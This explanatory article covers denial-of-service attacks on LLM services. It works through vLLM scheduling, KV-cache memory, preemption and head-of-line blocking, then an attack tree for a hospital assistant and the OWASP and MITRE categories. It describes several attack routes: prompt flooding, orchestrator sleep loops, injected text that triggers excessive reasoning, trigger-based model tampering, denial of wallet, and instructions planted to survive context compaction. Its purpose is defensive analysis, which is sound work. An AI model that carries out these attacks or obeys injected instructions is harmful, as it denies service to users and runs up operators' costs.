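# Resource starvation and resource exhaustion as denial-of-service mechanisms in LLM systems

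## How a language model service uses memory, compute and queues

A denial-of-service attack makes a computer service unavailable to its legitimate users, or too slow to use. Security engineers call the property under attack availability, as distinct from integrity (the answers are right) and confidentiality (secrets stay secret). In the classical case, an attacker sends enough traffic to fill a server's bandwidth or its table of open connections. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that systems built on neural networks instead run out mostly of computation and the associated memory, and that one ordinary-looking request can use far more of these than another.

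A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its users share expensive processors, the memory on those processors and a queue for both. A shared resource can run out for everyone (resource exhaustion), or a single request or component can fail to get a resource it needs while the system still has some (resource starvation). Both arise from how a language model service handles ordinary requests.

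### The path of one request

When someone types a question into a chatbot, software called a serving engine handles the request between the network and the model. vLLM is a convenient example because it is open source. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through the code as it stood in August 2025. Commercial providers may run engines that differ in the details.

The question first reaches a gateway (in vLLM, the API server), which accepts the web request. This is also the natural place for a provider to check the user's key and count requests. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words. The model reads and writes in tokens, and providers usually bill by them. Tokenizing runs on ordinary processors, not on the GPUs (graphics processors) that run the model, but it can still cause delays. vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* recommends running several API servers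 when input processing becomes slower than the model itself.

If the provider runs several copies of the model, the gateway has to pick one for each request. vLLM scores each copy as four times its number of waiting requests plus its number of running ones, and picks the copy with the lowest score. For example, it would pick a copy with twenty requests running and none waiting, which scores 20, over a copy with ten running and three waiting, which scores 22. The score ignores the size of requests, so a one-line question counts as much as a request with a long report attached.

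The request joins a waiting queue at the chosen copy. Before each model step, a scheduler goes through the running requests, then the waiting ones in order of arrival or by priorities the operator sets, and checks whether enough memory is free for the next one. When there is enough, the request moves to the running queue, and the model processes it in two phases.

The first phase is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt and then produces the first token of the answer. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the GPU can work on them in parallel, and speed is usually limited by computing power. In the second phase, decode, the model generates each further token with one pass through the entire model, taking only the latest token as new input. These passes must run one after another because each depends on the token before it. A decoding step involves rather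 little arithmetic, but the GPU must fetch all the model's weights (its learned numbers) from memory, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *FastServe*, timed the first few passes of a small model, OPT-2.7B, on one GPU with prompts of 128 to 1,024 tokens. The first pass took longer than the later ones every time, and it grew with the prompt. (What very long prompts cost is a subject of its own.)

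Decoding continues until the model emits an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the answer, or the request reaches a length limit. Callers can also specify strings that end the answer early. When decoding stops, the engine returns the request's memory to the free pool and the gateway closes the reply.

Engineers time the two phases separately. Time to first token (TTFT) runs from sending the request to receiving the first token, so it includes the wait in the queue as well as prefill. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average delay between successive tokens after that. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean TTFT of 0.15 seconds and a mean TPOT of 34.78 milliseconds under normal traffic for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model served from a single 48 GB GPU. At those rates, a 300-token answer takes 0.15 + 299 × 0.03478, or about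 10.5 seconds, and the user can start reading almost immediately.

If the same request waits five seconds in the queue, TTFT rises to 5.15 seconds and TPOT doesn't change. If the answer instead starts on time but freezes for ten seconds halfway through, TTFT is unaffected and TPOT roughly doubles, to 68 milliseconds. Averaging over 299 gaps makes the ten-second freeze look like a slightly slow stream, so careful measurements also report the slowest one per cent.

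### Why nobody can price a request on arrival

A classical image classifier does about the same amount of work on every picture, so its operator can plan for it. A language model's workload is only partly predictable. Wu and colleagues point out that the time of any single pass is easy to forecast from the model and the hardware, and that the prompt's length, known on arrival, determines the prefill time. But the number of decoding passes isn't known in advance, because it depends on what the model writes.

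Two users can each send a fifteen-token prompt, one asking for the capital of France and the other for a short novel. Prefill takes the same amount of compute for both, but decoding may take a thousand times as much for the novel. Answer lengths also vary a great deal in real traffic. In *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, the paper that introduced vLLM, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) compared a set of short instructions with a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. They found that the answers in the conversations were 5.8 times as long on average and varied more in length.

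Two limits cap the length of an answer. A caller may set a maximum number of output tokens, and every model has a context window, the largest combined number of input and output tokens it can handle in one request. Most answers end far below these limits, so the limits are poor estimates of actual length. A serving engine can therefore reserve memory for the longest possible answer and waste most of it, or admit a request based on the memory it needs now and handle a shortage if one occurs. How much this choice matters depends on how much memory each token takes.

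### The KV cache

To produce a token, the model relates it to every earlier token in the request. Each earlier token takes part in this through two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in every layer of the network. Recomputing all of them at each step would be absurdly wasteful, so the engine keeps them in GPU memory until the request ends. This store is the KV cache, and its size for each token is

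2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Each layer has several heads that relate tokens to one another in parallel, and the head dimension is the length of the key or value list that each head keeps for a token.

Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for example, has 36 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit numbers (two bytes each), according to its published configuration file. The keys and values for one token therefore take 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or about 147 KB, while the token's text would take four or five bytes on a disk.

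Older models needed more cache memory per token. Kwon and colleagues did the same calculation for OPT-13B, which has 40 layers and doesn't share keys and values between heads, and got 800 KB. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, each shared by four query heads. Without this sharing, it would need four times as much memory per token, about 590 KB. Wu and colleagues note that sharing can reduce quality and that the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

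On a 48 GB card, an operator who lets vLLM use 90 per cent of the memory, as Wang and colleagues did, has 43.2 GB available. The model's files in Qwen's repository total 16.4 GB, nearly all of it weights, which stay in GPU memory the whole time. That leaves just under 27 GB. The computation itself also needs some working space, which vLLM measures with a trial run when it starts. Assuming 25 GB remains after that, the card has room for about 170,000 tokens across all users at once, at 147,456 bytes each.

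The pool can hold 170 requests if each is a short exchange of 1,000 tokens, but only five if each holds 32,000 tokens, which is close to the native context window of 32,768 given in Qwen's model card. The card also describes a way to extend the window to 131,072 tokens, and one request of that length would occupy 19.3 GB, more than three quarters of the pool. The same calculation applies to a larger provider, which has many more GPUs, and bigger ones, but also bigger models and more users.

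### Batching, old and new

Cached tokens limit how many requests can run together, and a service needs to run many together to be economical. Each decoding step has to read the 16.4 GB of weights whether it serves one user or forty, so with forty users a single read produces forty tokens.

Older engines used static batching, in which the engine collects some requests, runs them as one batch, and starts the next batch only when all of them have finished. If a batch has four requests whose answers need 10, 50, 100 and 500 tokens, and each step takes roughly 35 milliseconds, the batch lasts 500 steps, or about 17.5 seconds. The slot holding the 10-token answer does no useful work for 490 of those steps, and the four slots together waste 1,340 of their 2,000 steps. A fifth request sent just after the batch starts waits about 17.5 seconds to begin.

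With continuous batching, the scheduler chooses which requests to run at every decoding step, an idea Wu and colleagues credit to a research system named Orca. Finished requests leave at once and waiting ones take their places, so in the example the fifth request enters after ten steps, about a third of a second. The 500-token answer takes as long as before, but it now takes up one place in the batch instead of holding up all the other requests.

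The older engines also wasted memory. They stored each request's cache in one unbroken block and, because they didn't know how long the answer would be, reserved enough space for the longest possible one. The card above would have room for five reservations of 32,768 tokens, so a sixth user would be turned away even if the first five needed only short answers. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4 to 38.2 per cent of the cache memory in 2023 systems held actual tokens.

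Their remedy, PagedAttention, is modeled on how operating systems manage memory. It divides the cache into small blocks (16 tokens by default in current vLLM) that can sit anywhere in GPU memory, and gives a request a new block only when its last one is full. Each request therefore wastes at most part of one block. Their 2023 paper reported two to four times the throughput of earlier systems at the same latency, though that comparison does not cover current engines. Because vLLM no longer reserves memory for each request's worst case, it can accept more requests than the memory could hold if they all grew to their maximum length.

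With continuous batching, one long prefill could fill a whole step and stall every other user's stream. Current vLLM splits long prefills into chunks. Each step has a token budget, which goes first to answers already in progress and then to prefill. With a budget of 8,192 tokens and forty answers in progress, a 20,000-token prompt takes three steps to prefill. According to vLLM, a smaller budget keeps running streams smoother but delays the first token for new users.

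Wu and colleagues, who propose a rival scheduler, object that chunking makes the GPU read the weights and the cache again for every chunk, which delays the first token. They also argue that long answers are a more frequent bottleneck than long prompts. The disagreement is partly about which users need protection. Chunking protects users whose answers are already streaming against delays caused by someone else's long prompt, but it does little for a request queued behind long answers.

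Some operators run prefill and decode on separate machines and send the finished cache from the prefill machines to the decode machines. Bursts of long prompts then go to machines that aren't generating answers.

### Preemption and head-of-line blocking

An engine that admits requests based on what they need now will sometimes admit too many. Suppose forty people send Qwen3-8B prompts of 2,000 tokens each at about the same time. The prompts fill 80,000 of the 170,000 places in the pool, so the scheduler correctly admits all forty. The answers then together add forty tokens at each step. If none of them ends early, the pool is full when each answer reaches 2,250 tokens.

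At this point the scheduler has to preempt a running request to free its memory. vLLM normally picks the request that arrived last and evicts its entire cache, because a request can't use a partial one. In the example, this frees space for 4,250 tokens. The other thirty-nine requests fill that space in 109 steps, or about four seconds, and the scheduler must then preempt again unless one of them has finished.

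The engine can resume the removed request later. It either copies the request's cache to the computer's main memory and loads it back, which engineers call swapping, or discards the cache and recomputes it. Current vLLM recomputes by default. Kwon and colleagues explain that this is faster than repeating the 2,250 decoding steps, because the engine already has the text of the half-finished answer. It can append this text to the prompt and rebuild the cache for all 4,250 tokens in a single prefill. The user sees the answer stop mid-sentence and resume some time later. Recomputing also makes the service repeat work when capacity is already short. The vLLM guide treats frequent preemption as a sign of bad tuning and advises operators to admit fewer requests at once or find more memory for the cache.

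The preempted request goes back to the front of the waiting queue, where it can block the requests behind it. To resume, it needs room for slightly more than 4,250 tokens, but the pool has a little less than that free, and the running answers keep using more. A new user then sends a 200-token prompt. The pool has plenty of room for it, but the scheduler stops at the first request that does not fit, so the new prompt has to wait.

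In head-of-line blocking, requests that could be served wait because the one at the front of the queue cannot be. According to Wang and colleagues, if the first request needs more memory blocks than are free, every later request, however small, waits until enough blocks are free for the first request or that request leaves the queue.

Kwon and colleagues chose first-come-first-served order for fairness and to prevent starvation. If small requests could go ahead whenever they fit, they could keep taking memory as it came free, and a large request at the front might wait forever. The strict order guarantees the large request its turn but makes every request behind it wait. Wu and colleagues let short jobs overtake long ones in their scheduler, FastServe, and then had to add a periodic check for long jobs that never get to run.

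Wu and colleagues use "head-of-line blocking" more loosely, for any case in which long jobs hold the places that short newcomers need. They measured the share of a request's total time spent waiting. Requests of uniform length spent little of their time waiting, even under heavy load. With the lengths found in real conversations and instructions, waiting made up as much as 90 per cent of the total on a server at or near full load. The contrast with uniform requests is more informative than the 90 per cent figure, because it shows that the delays come from the mixture of short and long jobs as well as the amount of traffic.

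Full caches also slow requests that are neither waiting nor preempted, though less severely. At every decoding step the GPU must read the weights and the cached keys and values of all running requests. Wang and colleagues model the time of a step as a fixed part plus a part proportional to the total number of cached tokens. So one user's long conversation slightly slows the streams of co-tenants, the other users whose requests run on the same hardware.

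### What an agent adds

An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and acts on the model's output. It runs a search, queries a database or executes code, then puts the result into the next prompt and calls the model again. Many agents also begin with retrieval, which looks up passages in a document store and adds them to the prompt before the first call.

Each of those calls goes through the whole process, from the gateway to the release of memory, with its own place in the queue and its own unknown length. The prompts also grow, because the model keeps nothing between calls and the agent has to resend the history. If an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and each round adds 1,500 tokens of model output and tool results, the tenth prompt is 15,500 tokens long and the ten prompts total 87,500 tokens.

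Prefix caching avoids much of this computation. When a request ends, its blocks return to the free pool, but their contents remain until another request needs the space. If the next prompt begins with the same text, the engine reuses the matching blocks and skips their prefill, though decoding takes as much computation as before. In the example, the engine would then process about 15,500 prompt tokens in all. But while the agent waits for a slow tool, other users' requests may overwrite the blocks, and the next call then has to prefill the entire history.

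The tools also depend on resources other than GPUs, such as database connections, places in a search service's queue, and quotas on third-party APIs. An agent can be stuck waiting for one of these while the model server has spare capacity. Gu and colleagues count the chain of agent calls and the guardrails (filters that check a model's inputs and outputs) among the things that requests share, along with the scheduler and the KV cache, so when one tenant's requests start to use far more resources, the other tenants get worse service.

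The context window limits the length of a single request, but an agent's task has no such built-in limit. Even if each call is limited to 1,000 output tokens, the task can still run for ten calls or ten thousand unless someone also limits the number of calls.

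## Starvation and exhaustion: what separates them

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) distinguishes resource starvation, in which a component is blocked, from resource exhaustion, in which the system is generally overloaded. The distinction is part of its analysis of how an attacker could cut off access to electronic health records. Suppose a task run by a hospital's LLM agent never completes. It might cause starvation by tying up a single component that other work depends on, or exhaustion by using so much memory and compute that everyone's requests slow down.

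### The health-records attack tree

The analysis covers a representative design for a healthcare assistant and did not involve attacking a running system. Patients and clinicians type questions into a web application. An orchestrator, the software that runs the agent behind the application, plans the steps, calls the tools and passes along intermediate results. It can fetch data from the hospital's record platform, call outside services such as a translator or a clinical knowledge base, and send the assembled material to a language model, which writes the guidance.

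An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew separate trees for interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and disrupting access to records. In the disruption tree, the records may stay secret and correct, but a doctor in an emergency can't open them in time.

Every path through this tree begins with a missing or badly configured control. The system may have no limit on the rate of queries, leave unused sessions open, authenticate users poorly, let malformed or recursive prompts through, or take unlimited input from plugins. Any one of these is enough, and the attacker can then take one of seven routes:

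- Prompt flooding. The attacker submits ordinary queries over and over, or sends recursive instructions that lead the model into nested reasoning.
- Orchestrator abuse. The attacker sets off endless cycles between tools and agents, or ties up compute and memory with sleep commands and long loops. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the sleep commands and long loops resource starvation attacks.
- Resource exhaustion. The attacker uses up memory, compute or task queues directly, with very large prompts or with many tasks submitted at once.
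- External dependencies. The attacker intercepts calls to an outside service, or knocks that service offline, and the assistant stalls while it waits.
- Prompt injection. Malicious text takes over the model's behavior and causes excessive reasoning or long chains of internal tasks.
- Model tampering. The attacker interferes with the model's training so that it runs inefficiently, or stalls when it meets a particular trigger.
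- Access control abuse. An unauthorized user gets around the limits and reaches privileged functions that use a lot of resources.

Nagaraja and Bahsi write that starvation and exhaustion both reduce availability, but that starvation deprives "specific internal processes" while exhaustion overloads "system-wide resources".

A sleep command can cause starvation. Suppose the orchestrator has eight workers, each of which runs one task at a time, and only one has permission to query the record platform. If a task on that worker sleeps for an hour, it uses almost no processor time but stops all record lookups, while the other seven workers carry on as usual. An attacker can cause exhaustion by sending prompts large enough to fill the GPU memory that holds every user's KV cache. Then nobody gets normal service, including people whose questions have nothing to do with health records.

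The seven routes don't match this distinction neatly because they mostly describe the attacker's methods, while starvation and exhaustion are effects. Prompt flooding depletes shared throughput, which is exhaustion as Nagaraja and Bahsi describe it, but it has its own branch. Taking the translator offline deprives one part of the assistant of something it needs, which sounds like starvation, but it also has its own branch. The tree is a good checklist of attack routes, but an engineer still has to work out how each one affects the system.

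Nagaraja and Bahsi's scores don't separate the two effects either. They rated each route with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for the severity of software flaws. Its exploitability score multiplies ratings for how close the attacker has to be, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a legitimate user has to do something. They scored the attack itself and the easiest of the missing controls to exploit, and gave the route the lower score. Orchestrator abuse and resource exhaustion both scored 3.89. Adding 3.60 for the harm to availability and rounding up gives each a total of 7.5, or "High". Prompt flooding was slightly harder to carry out, at 2.84, and its total was 6.5.

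Nagaraja and Bahsi did not score starvation separately. For the whole orchestrator branch, they used a published vulnerability as a stand-in for infinite agent or tool loops. They caution that equal scores don't imply equal weaknesses or equal remedies, and that this version of CVSS cannot represent recursive agent loops or requests that an attacker has inflated to use more resources. The scores estimate how easy an attack would be, based on an early-stage design. Nagaraja and Bahsi did not measure how much service a hospital would lose.

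### A process that waits and a pool that is empty

Both terms predate language models. In operating systems, a process starves when it waits indefinitely for a resource that the scheduler keeps giving to others. For example, a badly written scheduler might alternate between the first two tasks on its list and never run the third. Starvation differs from deadlock, in which every process in a group waits for a resource that another member holds, so none of those resources is released. An algorithm is starvation-free if only a finite number of other processes can go ahead of any waiting process.

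Exhaustion describes a pool with nothing left in it, such as memory with no free space or a table with no free entries. In the older usage, starvation is a condition of a process and exhaustion is a condition of a pool. A system can have either, both or neither.

The strict definition of starvation, which requires a process to wait forever, doesn't suit a chatbot, because a user who gives up after a minute gets no answer even if the scheduler would have run the request later. In a language model service, a request or component counts as starved if it can't proceed for lack of a resource that the system still has.

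Starvation can happen without exhaustion. Suppose the operator of the 48 GB card from the earlier example, which has room for about 170,000 cached tokens, allows overnight reports to run only when no chat is running. Ten chats of 1,000 tokens each would leave 94 per cent of that room free, yet no report could start while any chat was running. An attacker could therefore stop the reports by keeping a single chat running.

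Exhaustion can also occur without starvation. Suppose 170 requests of 1,000 tokens each fill the same pool and each takes 20 seconds, so that 8.5 places come free per second. If another 170 requests are waiting and new ones arrive at 8.5 per second, requests are served in order of arrival, each after a wait of about 20 seconds. The service is equally poor for everyone, but every request is answered.

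If arrivals rise to 10 per second, the queue grows by 1.5 requests every second. After ten minutes, 1,070 requests are waiting, and a new request waits just over two minutes. The scheduler is still fair, but many users will have closed the page by then.

Exhaustion often causes starvation, because once a pool is full, some rule has to determine which request gets the space that comes free. Letting small requests go first can starve a large one, while strict arrival order leads to head-of-line blocking.

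Starvation for one resource can also exhaust another, because a component that is waiting usually keeps the resources it already has. Suppose the hospital's outside translator stops responding. Each agent that needs a translation waits and keeps its worker. Once eight agents are waiting, they hold all eight workers, and the orchestrator can't start any task, including those that need no translation. Nagaraja and Bahsi note that this kind of stall can be silent, and a graph of GPU load would not show it.

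The fork bomb shows how loosely people use "starvation" and "exhaustion". It is a program that keeps starting copies of itself, each of which does the same. The copies take up processor time and fill the process table, the operating system's list of everything that is running. Descriptions of fork bombs commonly blame the resulting slowdown on "resource starvation", but the process table is a shared pool, and filling it is exhaustion. Starvation follows when someone tries to start a program to kill the copies and can't get an entry in the table. Memory usually doesn't run short, because modern Unix systems let a process and its copy share memory until one of them changes it.

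Linux has capped the number of processes per user by default since 2011. If the cap is low enough, the copies use up the attacker's own allowance and stop, so other users can still start programs.

### Three questions for any case

Because the labels are imprecise, it helps to ask which resource an attack makes scarce, who goes without it, and whether service recovers when the attacker's request ends. The table applies these three questions to examples from the health-records tree and to a memory leak, in which a program never releases memory it has finished using.

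| Case | What is short | Who goes without | When the attacker's request ends | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A task sleeps on the only worker that can read records | That worker | Tasks that need records | Lookups resume | Starvation |
| Very large prompts fill the KV cache | GPU memory | Everyone on that server | Memory comes free, but a backlog remains | Exhaustion |
| Many tasks arrive at once and fill the queue | Places in the queue | Every new task | The tasks already in the queue still have to run | Exhaustion |
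| An attacker overloads the outside translator | Translations | Tasks that need one | Service resumes once the translator does | Starvation, then exhaustion if waiting tasks hold every worker |
| Requests trigger a memory leak | Memory | Eventually everyone | No recovery until someone restarts the program | Exhaustion |

Identifying which resource is short keeps people from buying the wrong thing. For example, more GPU memory would not help the hospital whose record worker is asleep.

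Monitoring needs to account for who goes without the resource. Exhaustion is usually obvious on a dashboard, because some gauge reads 100 per cent. But in the overnight reports example, memory use is 6 per cent and every chat is fast, so the averages look excellent. An operator would notice the problem only by tracking how long each class of request has been waiting.

The answer to the recovery question helps the operator decide what to do next, although it doesn't separate starvation from exhaustion, as the table shows. Even after the attacker's request ends and all the memory is free, the requests that arrived during the attack are still in the queue. If legitimate requests arrive at 6 per second and an attack stops all processing for a minute, 360 of them are waiting when it ends. A server that can complete 8.5 per second shortens the queue by 2.5 per second, so it needs another 144 seconds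 to catch up, and the one-minute attack disrupts the service for nearly three and a half minutes in total. Gu and colleagues recommend that researchers report the slowdown during an attack, the backlog when it ends, and the recovery time.

The three questions don't settle every case, partly because people can disagree about where the system ends. An engineer who looks after the orchestrator would call eight stuck workers an exhausted pool, while the hospital, whose staff can still open records through other software, would call it starvation of one component. Nagaraja and Bahsi's phrases "specific internal processes" and "system-wide resources" both depend on where someone draws that boundary.

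Quotas also make the two hard to tell apart. If a thief with a stolen key uses up a customer's daily token allowance, the customer's pool is exhausted, but from the provider's side one customer is starved while machines sit idle. Both descriptions are accurate, and it is useful for an incident report to record that the allowance ran out and one customer lost service.

Slowness alone is harder to classify as starvation or exhaustion. A long conversation can slightly slow every co-tenant's stream without emptying any resource pool or blocking any request. Whether this counts as denial of service depends on how much of the delay in one part of the system reaches the user.

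### From a slow stage to a failed service

Security researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an amplification factor, which is the resource use or delay under attack divided by that of a normal request. Gu and colleagues define the normal request as the median of a set of harmless inputs matched to the attack and run on the same model, hardware and settings. The factor depends heavily on this baseline. A 2,000-token answer is an amplification of 40 if normal answers have 50 tokens, but only 4 if they have 500.

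Even a well-measured factor describes just the part of the system that somebody measured. Suppose a request normally takes time T from start to finish, and one stage accounts for a share f of it. The attacker makes that stage A times slower. The other stages still take (1 − f)T, and the slowed stage now takes fAT. Adding these and dividing by T gives the formula in Gu and colleagues' survey:

end-to-end factor = 1 + f(A − 1)

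Suppose the hospital assistant normally answers in 10 seconds, of which the translator takes half a second, so f is 0.05. If an attack makes the translator 40 times slower, translation takes 20 seconds and everything else still takes 9.5, for a total of 29.5 seconds. The formula gives the same result, 1 + 0.05 × 39 = 2.95, so the full answer takes about three times as long.

A threefold delay may or may not matter. If the web application abandons requests after a deadline D, the attack causes a failure only when the end-to-end factor is greater than D/T. Rearranged, the condition is

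A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

With a deadline of 30 seconds, the attacker must slow the translator by a factor of more than 1 + 2/0.05 = 41, so a factor of 40 narrowly fails. If translation normally took half of the ten seconds, a factor over 5 would be enough. The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that the attack changes nothing else. Gu and colleagues present it as a first approximation, and most of the six conditions they list for a system failure concern things it assumes or omits.

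The formula already includes two of the conditions, the stage's share of the total time and the attacker's headroom compared with the slack before the deadline. Gu and colleagues cite SlowTrack, an attack on the camera software of self-driving cars, which slowed the object-tracking stage by an average of 453.8 times and the whole camera pipeline by 28.4 times. Those numbers fit the formula if tracking normally takes about 6 per cent of the pipeline's time.

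Headroom is the limit on the attacked quantity, such as the maximum output length. In that case, an attack can increase output by at most a factor of roughly the limit divided by the length of a normal answer. Operators often leave this limit high. Gu and colleagues report that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had output limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

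They use "clipping" to describe what happens when a cap or timeout takes effect. The delay stops growing, but the user gets a truncated answer or a refusal, so the harm is to the usefulness of the response rather than its speed. In one test they describe, an attack called AESOP targeted a pipeline of several models, and the defences could either let throughput collapse or discard 96.7 per cent of the data. Judged by latency alone, the second outcome would have counted as a success.

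Accumulation covers anything that outlasts a single request, such as the backlog in the earlier example. SlowTrack's false objects stayed in the tracker's memory from one video frame to the next, and the average number of objects it tracked rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7. Each new frame then took longer to process because of the objects left over from earlier frames.

Sharing means that the victim may be someone other than the sender, so researchers have to measure how long other users wait. Sharing can also magnify a modest attack. In a study that Gu and colleagues cite, an attack named GateDrain raised demand on a cloud service by a factor of 2.16. Because the service was already near capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate requests (the delay that 99 per cent of them stay under) rose by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8, depending on how the requests arrived.

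Queueing theory explains why. In the simplest model, with one server and random arrivals, the average time a request spends in the system is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the fraction of capacity in use. Doubling the load from 45 to 90 per cent raises this factor from about 1.8 to 10, so requests take more than five times as long. An attack can therefore cause something very like exhaustion before any pool is empty.

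The sixth condition is what the system does with a late result. In simulated driving, the SlowTrack attack caused crashes in about 95 per cent of cases, against about 30 per cent for earlier attacks. If the car stopped safely whenever its camera processing fell behind, the same delay would block a lane instead of causing a crash. Similarly, the hospital assistant could be designed to wait for the translator, leaving the clinician with nothing, or to show the untranslated record with a warning after five seconds.

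Most of the studies Gu and colleagues reviewed measured amplification at the model's boundary and did not report the stage's share, the deadline or the fallback. Without those details, the amplification factors are hard to convert into lost service, and a large factor is weak evidence of a dangerous attack.

### How OWASP and MITRE classify these harms

Developers who look up these attacks will mostly find them under other names. In 2023, OWASP, a community project that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a top ten for language model applications. The fourth entry, *LLM04: Model Denial of Service*, describes an attacker who uses an exceptionally large amount of resources, which makes the service worse for everyone, including the attacker, and may also run up high costs.

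The examples in that entry include long inputs that overflow the context window and agents that fill a queue with tasks. In another, an LLM-driven tool reads a web page whose text causes it to request many more pages. OWASP lists these together, although some would starve a single component and others would drain a shared pool.

The 2025 edition replaced this entry with OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The new title refers to a weakness in the application, which lets users run excessive and uncontrolled inference (the work of running a trained model). Denial of service is now one of several possible results. Another is model theft, in which someone collects enough outputs to build an imitation of the model. Theft had its own entry in the 2023 list, but OWASP now covers it here because it depends on the same lack of limits.

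The new entry also introduces denial of wallet, an attack that runs up the victim's usage bill, whether or not the service slows down. The attack works because cloud providers charge by use and can often add capacity as demand grows. Suppose an application pays $10 per million output tokens and normally handles a thousand requests an hour with answers of 300 tokens, which costs $3 an hour. An attacker sends another thousand requests an hour, each producing an answer of 8,000 tokens. This adds $80 an hour to the bill, and users notice no change if the provider has spare capacity.

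According to OWASP, the burden falls on the service provider. When an application's owner rents the model from another company, the owner pays the bill and that company earns money from the attack.

Denial of wallet is neither starvation nor exhaustion while the money lasts, because everyone still gets normal service. That changes if the owner sets a hard spending limit. A monthly budget of $4,000 would comfortably cover the normal use in this example, but with the attack added it would run out in about two days. The budget is then an exhausted pool, but it doesn't refill when the attacker stops. Users have to wait for the next month or for somebody to approve more money. OWASP's 2023 entry had already mentioned higher bills for the host. In 2025, OWASP added a name for attacks whose purpose is to run up those bills.

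The non-profit MITRE maintains a more general catalogue of software flaws, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Its broadest relevant category is *CWE-400*, Uncontrolled Resource Consumption, which applies when a product doesn't properly control how it allocates and maintains a limited resource. MITRE gives "Resource Exhaustion" as an alternative name and marks the weakness as often prevalent in AI and machine learning. The listed consequences include slowdowns, crashes and the lock-out of legitimate users. MITRE adds that exhaustion can sometimes force a product to "fail open", meaning that its security checks stop working, so an attack on availability can also let an attacker bypass access controls.

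The same entry contains an example of a defence against exhaustion that causes starvation. A system can recognize an attacker and block that account for a while. MITRE points out that an attacker who impersonates a legitimate user can then get that user locked out. The user is denied service even though the server has plenty of capacity.

Runaway loops fall under MITRE's *CWE-834*, Excessive Iteration, which covers programs that don't sufficiently limit how many times a loop runs. Even a finite loop can be harmful if each pass consumes enough resources, and one pass of an agent's loop can include a long prompt, a long answer and several tool calls. If every pass also keeps some memory allocated, the program may slow down first and crash later, so one bug can cause several of the effects discussed above.

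Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) connected the two catalogues in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* by matching OWASP's Unbounded Consumption to both MITRE categories. They labelled the combination "Resource Exhaustion and Economic DoS". The label does not mention starvation, and neither OWASP's two entries nor MITRE's definitions of the two weaknesses distinguish it from exhaustion. This is defensible in a catalogue, because the same programming mistake, a missing limit, can lead to either effect.

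It is less helpful for diagnosis. MITRE discourages assigning either category to a specific vulnerability because both are so general, and points to narrower entries instead. One of the narrower entries under Excessive Iteration covers blocking code in a single-threaded program that should never block. Such a program serves many users by switching quickly between them on one thread, so a call that waits holds up all of them while the processor sits idle. A sleep command can do nearly the same thing to an orchestrator, and adding processors or memory would not fix it.

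## Oversized prompts and context overflow

Every language model has a limit on prompt length, because the prompt and the answer have to fit in the context window together. The software in front of the model may reject or shorten a prompt that exceeds this limit, but if a long prompt just fits, the model processes every token.

Rejecting an oversized prompt normally causes neither starvation nor exhaustion, because the server only receives and tokenizes the text before returning an error. Shortening the prompt harms only that conversation. If the application removes a record the task needs to continue, the task starves while the rest of the service runs normally. If the task continues but gives a worse answer, quality suffers without starvation or exhaustion. Accepting long prompts can cause exhaustion, because each one uses computing time and cache memory that all users share.

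In their health-records tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi list "memory bombing" under resource exhaustion and describe it as large prompts that cause "token overflow or context spills". That classification fits a prompt that fills the shared KV cache, but not text that overflows one conversation's context window, because every other conversation keeps its own window.

### Prompts over the limit

According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, the Claude API used to cut overlong requests silently. Starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it returns an error if the prompt and output tokens together exceed the context window.

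The API can reject a prompt that would fit by itself, because the limit applies to the prompt and the output allowance combined. Suppose a model has a window of 200,000 tokens and a program sends a prompt of 195,000 while allowing up to 8,000 tokens of output. The total is 203,000, so the request fails. According to Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, then retries with a smaller output allowance (5,000 would be enough here). If no reduction can make the request fit, it compacts the conversation by replacing earlier turns with a summary. Resending the same request would produce the same error and add to the server's load.

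Users see an error, but they may not notice when text is dropped. Anthropic's *Context windows* notes that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can drop the oldest text first. Suppose a clinician begins a conversation with the hospital assistant by listing a patient's drug allergies, and later pastes in a long specialist report. If the context window can't hold both, the interface drops the allergies and keeps the report, and the assistant still answers at normal speed.

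Anthropic recommends compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary, as the main strategy for long conversations through the API. A summary keeps more information than deleting those turns would, but it can still lose an exact dose or a condition attached to an instruction. Writing the summary also takes a model call that reads a nearly full context.

Compaction can also preserve an attacker's instructions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents often summarize or prune their history, and that an attacker may plant instructions in early turns so that they survive this process. The paper argues for better monitoring and does not report an experiment on this attack.

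Text can lose influence even while still in the context window. Zhang and colleagues describe oversized tool results that push the application's own instructions out of the part of the prompt that the model effectively attends to. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context grows. A larger window therefore reduces rejections and truncation, but the model may still overlook what the clinician wrote at the start.

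### Prompts just under the limit

Prefill for an accepted prompt involves two main kinds of work, one of which grows linearly with prompt length. In this linear part, every token passes through the whole network, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of about 2 × parameters × length operations.

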